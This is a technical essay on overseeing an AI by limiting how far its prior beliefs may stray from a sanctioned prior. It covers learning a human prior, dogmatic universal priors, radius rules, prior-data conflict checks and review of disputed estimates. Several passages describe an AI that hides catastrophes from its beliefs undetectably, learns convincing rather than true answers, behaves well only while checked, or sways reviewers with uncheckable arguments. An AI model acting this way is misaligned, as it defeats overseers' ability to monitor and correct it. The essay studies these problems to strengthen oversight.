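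A limit on an AI's predictions can't constrain how it chooses between hypotheses that make the same predictions. Suppose some catastrophes give no warning, so every monitor reads the same as it would for a harmless action until the harm is done. An AI could drop these catastrophes from its beliefs and still predict every reading up to that point correctly. To detect this, the auditor would have to ask the AI about such catastrophes directly and rely on the probability it states.

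## Who sets the sanctioned prior and how wide the limit should be

Someone has to choose the sanctioned prior, and if it is badly wrong, an AI whose beliefs stay close to it will be badly wrong too, even if the overseer can measure the distance perfectly. Someone also has to choose the maximum allowed distance, and the same number can be strict under one distance measure and very loose under another.

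### The prior that training supplies

If nobody chooses a prior, training supplies one. Many functions fit any given set of training data, and a neural network's design and training method make it more likely to learn some of them than others. In 2020 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this tendency acts as a prior, and that it is a safety problem because it differs from the prior people would endorse. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives two reasons for this concern.

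People can train a model only on answers they can check. Suppose a network could learn to give either the true answer or the answer its trainers would find most convincing. Both policies give the same answer on every question the trainers can check, so the training data cannot change the odds between them. The network's own prior determines which one it learns. Christiano suspects that this prior favours the convincing answer, because a model of what trainers find plausible may be simpler than a model of facts they can't see.

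The other reason is that many different goals would lead a system to predict well while someone is checking. A program with such a goal might be simple enough for the network's prior to favour it, and it might stop predicting well once it expected no further correction. Christiano was unsure how serious either problem would be in practice.

### Learning the human prior

Christiano's remedy is to have a machine search for background beliefs and have people judge them. Suppose an overseer has many past questions with known outcomes and wants answers to new questions of a different kind.

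1. A search proposes a long text, B, that contains rules of thumb, causal claims and estimates of important quantities.
2. People judge how plausible B is without looking at the past outcomes. They also predict individual outcomes on the assumption that B is true. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, so that the search can score many texts.
3. The search looks for the text with the highest score, log prior(B) + Σ log P(outcome | question, B).
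4. People who can consult the winning text answer a random sample of the new questions. A network learns to imitate their answers and handles the rest.

The score is the logarithm of the numerator in Bayes' rule, so enough data can outweigh the human prior. If people find one text 1,000 times as plausible as another, but the second gives each past outcome a 10% higher probability, the first scores higher after 50 outcomes and the second scores higher after 100. In the last step, the network answers questions from the same pool as the ones people answered, so its own prior has less influence on how it handles unfamiliar questions.

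The main difficulty is judging the text. To compete with a network trained directly on the data, B would have to contain about as much knowledge as that network, and nobody could read it all. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that this matters less for using the text, since a person answering one question needs only the relevant passages. But the plausibility of B is the probability that everything in it is true, so a single false claim makes it zero. If B makes 1,000 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, the whole text has a probability of about 0.00004. If the claims are either all true or all false, that probability is 0.99.

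If people judge only small groups of claims, their judgements may not be enough to calculate the probability that all the claims are true. For example, suppose three claims about a roll of a fair four-sided die are "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4". Each claim has a probability of one half, the two claims in any pair are both true with a probability of one quarter, and all three are true with a probability of one quarter. If we change the last claim to "2 or 3", the probabilities for single claims and pairs stay the same, but the probability that all three are true falls to zero.

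In 2022 Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger examined whether a weaker assumption might work, such as that each claim depends on only a few others. Irving doubted it, because a language model can turn a sentence about huskies into one about tomatoes through a long series of small changes, and each sentence in the series is closely related to many of its neighbours. He also thought B would probably resemble the network's own weights. The proposal would then require researchers to interpret those weights, which it was meant to avoid.

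Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* restates the proposal and stresses that overseers need access to everything the model knows. Otherwise, the model could suggest plans that look good to them but have serious consequences they can't foresee. Barnes has also said that no version yet described seems likely to work. Even a successful version would leave a network that imitates people, and it might do so only as a means to some other goal. The proposal is more useful for describing what a sanctioned prior for a very knowledgeable system would require than for producing one.

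### A prior over everything

An overseer might try to avoid relying on human opinion by choosing a prior that covers every computable possibility. Solomonoff induction uses such a prior to make predictions. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, starts with a prior over all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

A prior that covers every environment must still give each one a weight. That weight depends on the length of the environment's program, which depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters little for prediction in the long run, because it changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this guarantee does not extend to agents that act.

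Their main example is a "dogmatic" prior, which can be built around any computable policy, however foolish. The prior favors a punishing world that behaves just like the ordinary mixture of worlds while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the prior odds on the punishing world are 100 to 1, departing from the policy has an expected value of at most 1/101, so the agent obeys whenever obedience earns more than 0.01. The agent also never finds out that it is wrong, because as long as it obeys, the punishing world and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations and the odds stay at 100 to 1.

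The prior in this example gives some probability to every computable environment, including the true one. The agent still goes wrong because its prior determines which evidence it collects. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from taking any action.

Requiring a "natural" programming language does not remove the choice. If "natural" means that a short program can translate to and from a reference language, someone still has to pick the reference language. The translator for the dogmatic prior above needs only 7 bits in one direction.

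More exploration would help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a time as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter warn that one agent designed to explore enough has to try actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, which an overseer worried about catastrophes could not accept.

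A distance limit protects against dogma if its centre is sound. The punishing world can gain at most 0.01 of probability within a contamination limit of 0.01 around an ordinary prior, and the agent would obey only where doing so reduced its expected reward by no more than about 1%. But even a density-ratio limit of k = 2 around the dogmatic prior would keep the odds on the punishing world at 50 to 1 or higher.

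Someone therefore has to judge what probabilities the prior assigns to particular hazards. Drug trials offer a workable model, in which the company proposes a prior and the regulator examines it before any data arrive. An AI's developer knows the most about the system but also gains the most from a prior that makes the system's actions look safe. That is a good reason to give someone else the final say over the probabilities of the worst outcomes.

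### A radius based on what data can detect

Economists who use robust control also have to decide how large a set of alternative models to consider. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) propose including models that are hard to distinguish from the decision maker's own using the available data.

Imagine a statistician who sees T observations and picks whichever of two models made them more probable. The detection-error probability, p, is the chance of picking the wrong model, averaged over the cases in which each model is true. It is 0.5 for identical models and falls towards zero as they become easier to tell apart. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* gives a formula for two bell curves of equal width, which we can write in terms of KL divergence per observation:

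p = Φ(−√(T × KL/2))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With 235 quarters of economic data, a p of 10% corresponds to 0.014 nats per quarter.

Unlike a penalty per nat, p has the same meaning in every model. When QuantEcon compares two models of consumption growth, the penalty that makes p equal to 10% in one makes it about 40% in the other. Hansen and Miao (2018) describe carrying such settings from one environment to another as an important open issue in *Aversion to Ambiguity and Model Misspecification in Dynamic Stochastic Environments*. An overseer who used one penalty for several AIs would face the same issue.

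But the detection rule is dangerous for rare hazards. Suppose the overseer tries to use records of how 1,000 past actions turned out to rule out Q, the hypothetical AI that gives catastrophe zero probability. The best test chooses Q unless the records include a catastrophe. This test is never wrong if Q is right, but if the sanctioned prior is right, it is wrong 37% of the time, because that is the chance of 1,000 actions without a catastrophe. The detection-error probability is therefore 18%. A limit that admitted every prior with a detection-error probability above 10% would admit Q until the overseer had about 1,600 records.

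The rule makes more sense in its original setting. The decision makers Anderson and colleagues describe plan for the worst model in the set, so a larger set makes them more cautious. An AI, by contrast, may hold any prior in its neighbourhood, including the most optimistic one, so a larger neighbourhood gives it more freedom.

Other rules use a forecaster's record. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to set the radius at a high quantile of its forecast errors, so that most errors fall inside. In *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026), the set contains every alternative consistent with the calibration tests a forecast has passed, and it shrinks as the tests become more demanding. Both concern forecasts of data rather than priors. An overseer could adapt them for common events, but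 a record without catastrophes gives little evidence of how wrong the estimate for catastrophe might be.

### Checking the centre against the data

An overseer can check whether the sanctioned prior fits what has happened, instead of asking how different a prior could be without anyone noticing. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (Al-Labadi and Evans, 2015) uses a check for conflict between prior and data. It calculates the probability, under the prior, of data at least as surprising as those observed. If this probability is very small, the truth probably lies where the prior put little weight.

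They simulated 20 measurements of an unknown quantity whose prior was a bell curve with mean 0.5 and variance 1.

| Average of the measurements | Probability of data this surprising | Largest likelihood / Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.81 | 4.7 |
| 4.09 | 0.0005 | 2,097 |

The last column shows the upper limit on amplification. This limit is far higher when the prior and the data conflict, so the check identifies cases where a fixed radius gives the least protection.

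The sanctioned prior gave an alarm from the better monitor a probability of 0.00289, so the check would flag every alarm, including those the monitor was built to raise. The check works better on the total number of alarms. If the alarms are independent, the overseer should expect about 3 in 1,000 actions, and 12 would clearly conflict with the prior, with a probability of roughly 0.00005. Al-Labadi and Evans also recommend checking the model before the prior, because 12 alarms could mean that the monitor has become less reliable.

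When the data conflict with a prior, statisticians can switch to one that assumes less. With an AI, the overseer should make that switch, because letting the AI choose its prior after seeing the evidence would create a loophole.

### Starting from the decision

The check can tell an overseer when to distrust the radius, but it can't supply one in advance. For that, the overseer can decide how far the AI's posterior may move from the sanctioned one after a particular report, then work backward. For a contamination class, Peter Huber's formula for the range of posteriors gives the answer directly:

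ε/(1 − ε) = (u − p) / [(1 − u) × r]

Here p is the sanctioned posterior for an event, u is the highest posterior the overseer will accept, and r is the largest likelihood within the event divided by Z. After an alarm from the better monitor, p is 0.346 and r is 346. If the overseer will accept a rise of 0.05 in the posterior, ε can be at most 0.00024. The lower end of the range of posteriors moves much less.

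The table applies a tolerance of 0.05, in either direction, to each measure, and also shows what a radius of 0.01 would allow. Harm scores are again 0, 1 and 100.

| Measure | Posterior for catastrophe at a radius of 0.01 | Radius that keeps it within 0.05 of 0.346 |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0 to 0.860 | 0.00020 |
| Contamination (ε) | 0.334 to 0.855 | 0.00024 |
| KL(AI‖sanctioned), nats | 0 to 0.816 | 0.000023 |
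| KL(sanctioned‖AI), nats | 0.000009 to 0.880 | 0.000024 |
| W1, units of harm | 0.322 to 0.368 | 0.020 |
| Log of the density-ratio bound (ln k) | 0.344 to 0.348 | 0.21 |

The figures in the last column all give the same guarantee for this alarm, although the largest is about 9,000 times the smallest. A regulation that set "a maximum divergence of 0.01" would therefore be meaningless unless it also named the measure, the order of its arguments and its units.

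Most of these radii would need recalculating for a different report. But if the AI and the overseer agree on the likelihoods, a ln k of 0.21 (k of about 1.24) keeps the AI's probability of any event within 0.054 of the overseer's, whatever evidence they see.

This approach seems the best of the three for an overseer, because it expresses the tolerance in terms of the decision the AI has to make. It can also be far stricter than the detection rule. With p set at 10%, the detection rule would not require a KL as small as 0.000023 nats until the overseer had records of about 140,000 actions. That strictness is a disadvantage if the sanctioned prior is wrong.

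### Locking in mistakes

Suppose the overseer puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a million, but the AI has good reason to think it is one in a thousand. A density-ratio limit of k = 2 caps the AI's estimate at about two in a million. A tighter limit discards more of the AI's knowledge, and the loss grows as AI systems come to know more than their overseers.

A defender of the limit can reply that it applies only to the prior and that evidence can still change the AI's mind. The table compares an AI that has to start from the mistaken prior with one that starts from the correct prior. The comparison treats the better monitor's alarms as independent.

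| Alarms | Starting from one in a million | Starting from one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.346 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.989 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.9999 |

Evidence corrects the mistake surprisingly fast for an error of a factor of a thousand, but still too late if the AI has to decide whether to halt after the first alarm.

In some cases, evidence never corrects a mistaken prior. If the sanctioned prior gives a hazard zero probability, and a limit on KL(AI‖sanctioned) or k forces the AI to do the same, no alarm can raise that probability. Evidence also can't settle the uncheckable questions that worry Christiano, and an agent with a dogmatic prior avoids the actions that would prove the prior wrong.

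The reply also depends on what counts as the prior. A modern AI has already trained on a vast amount of text before it reaches its overseer, and much of what it knows about hazards came from that text. If the overseer limits its beliefs at the end of training, the limit discards that evidence. Christiano's proposal avoids this by asking people for their prior first and then letting the data change it. An overseer could do something similar on a smaller scale by letting the AI depart from the sanctioned prior wherever it can produce specific evidence, such as accident reports, that justifies the change. The overseer could then check the evidence and the calculation without trusting the AI's overall judgement.

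Another reply is that a breach of the limit can trigger a review instead of a ban. The reviewers don't need to understand all the AI's reasons if the two priors predict different rates for some frequent event. Say the sanctioned probability of catastrophe is again one in a thousand, and the AI raises it to one in a hundred and lowers the probability of "harmless" by the same amount. The AI then expects about 12 alarms in 1,000 actions, while the overseer expects 3. If the monitor is reliable, the overseer could soon tell which prior is closer by counting alarms, and then correct either the AI or the sanctioned prior.

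But if the AI knows much more than the reviewers, it may persuade them with an argument that they can't assess. A sensible safeguard is to have the AI keep using the sanctioned figure during the review if it thinks a hazard is less likely than its overseer does, at least for actions that no one could undo. If it thinks the hazard is more likely, it can act on that belief by stopping to ask. This safeguard prevents some useful work whenever the AI's lower estimate is right, but it gives the reviewers time to find out.

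That answer is weakest for hazards that give no warning, because the overseer can't settle the dispute by counting alarms and has to decide by the arguments alone.
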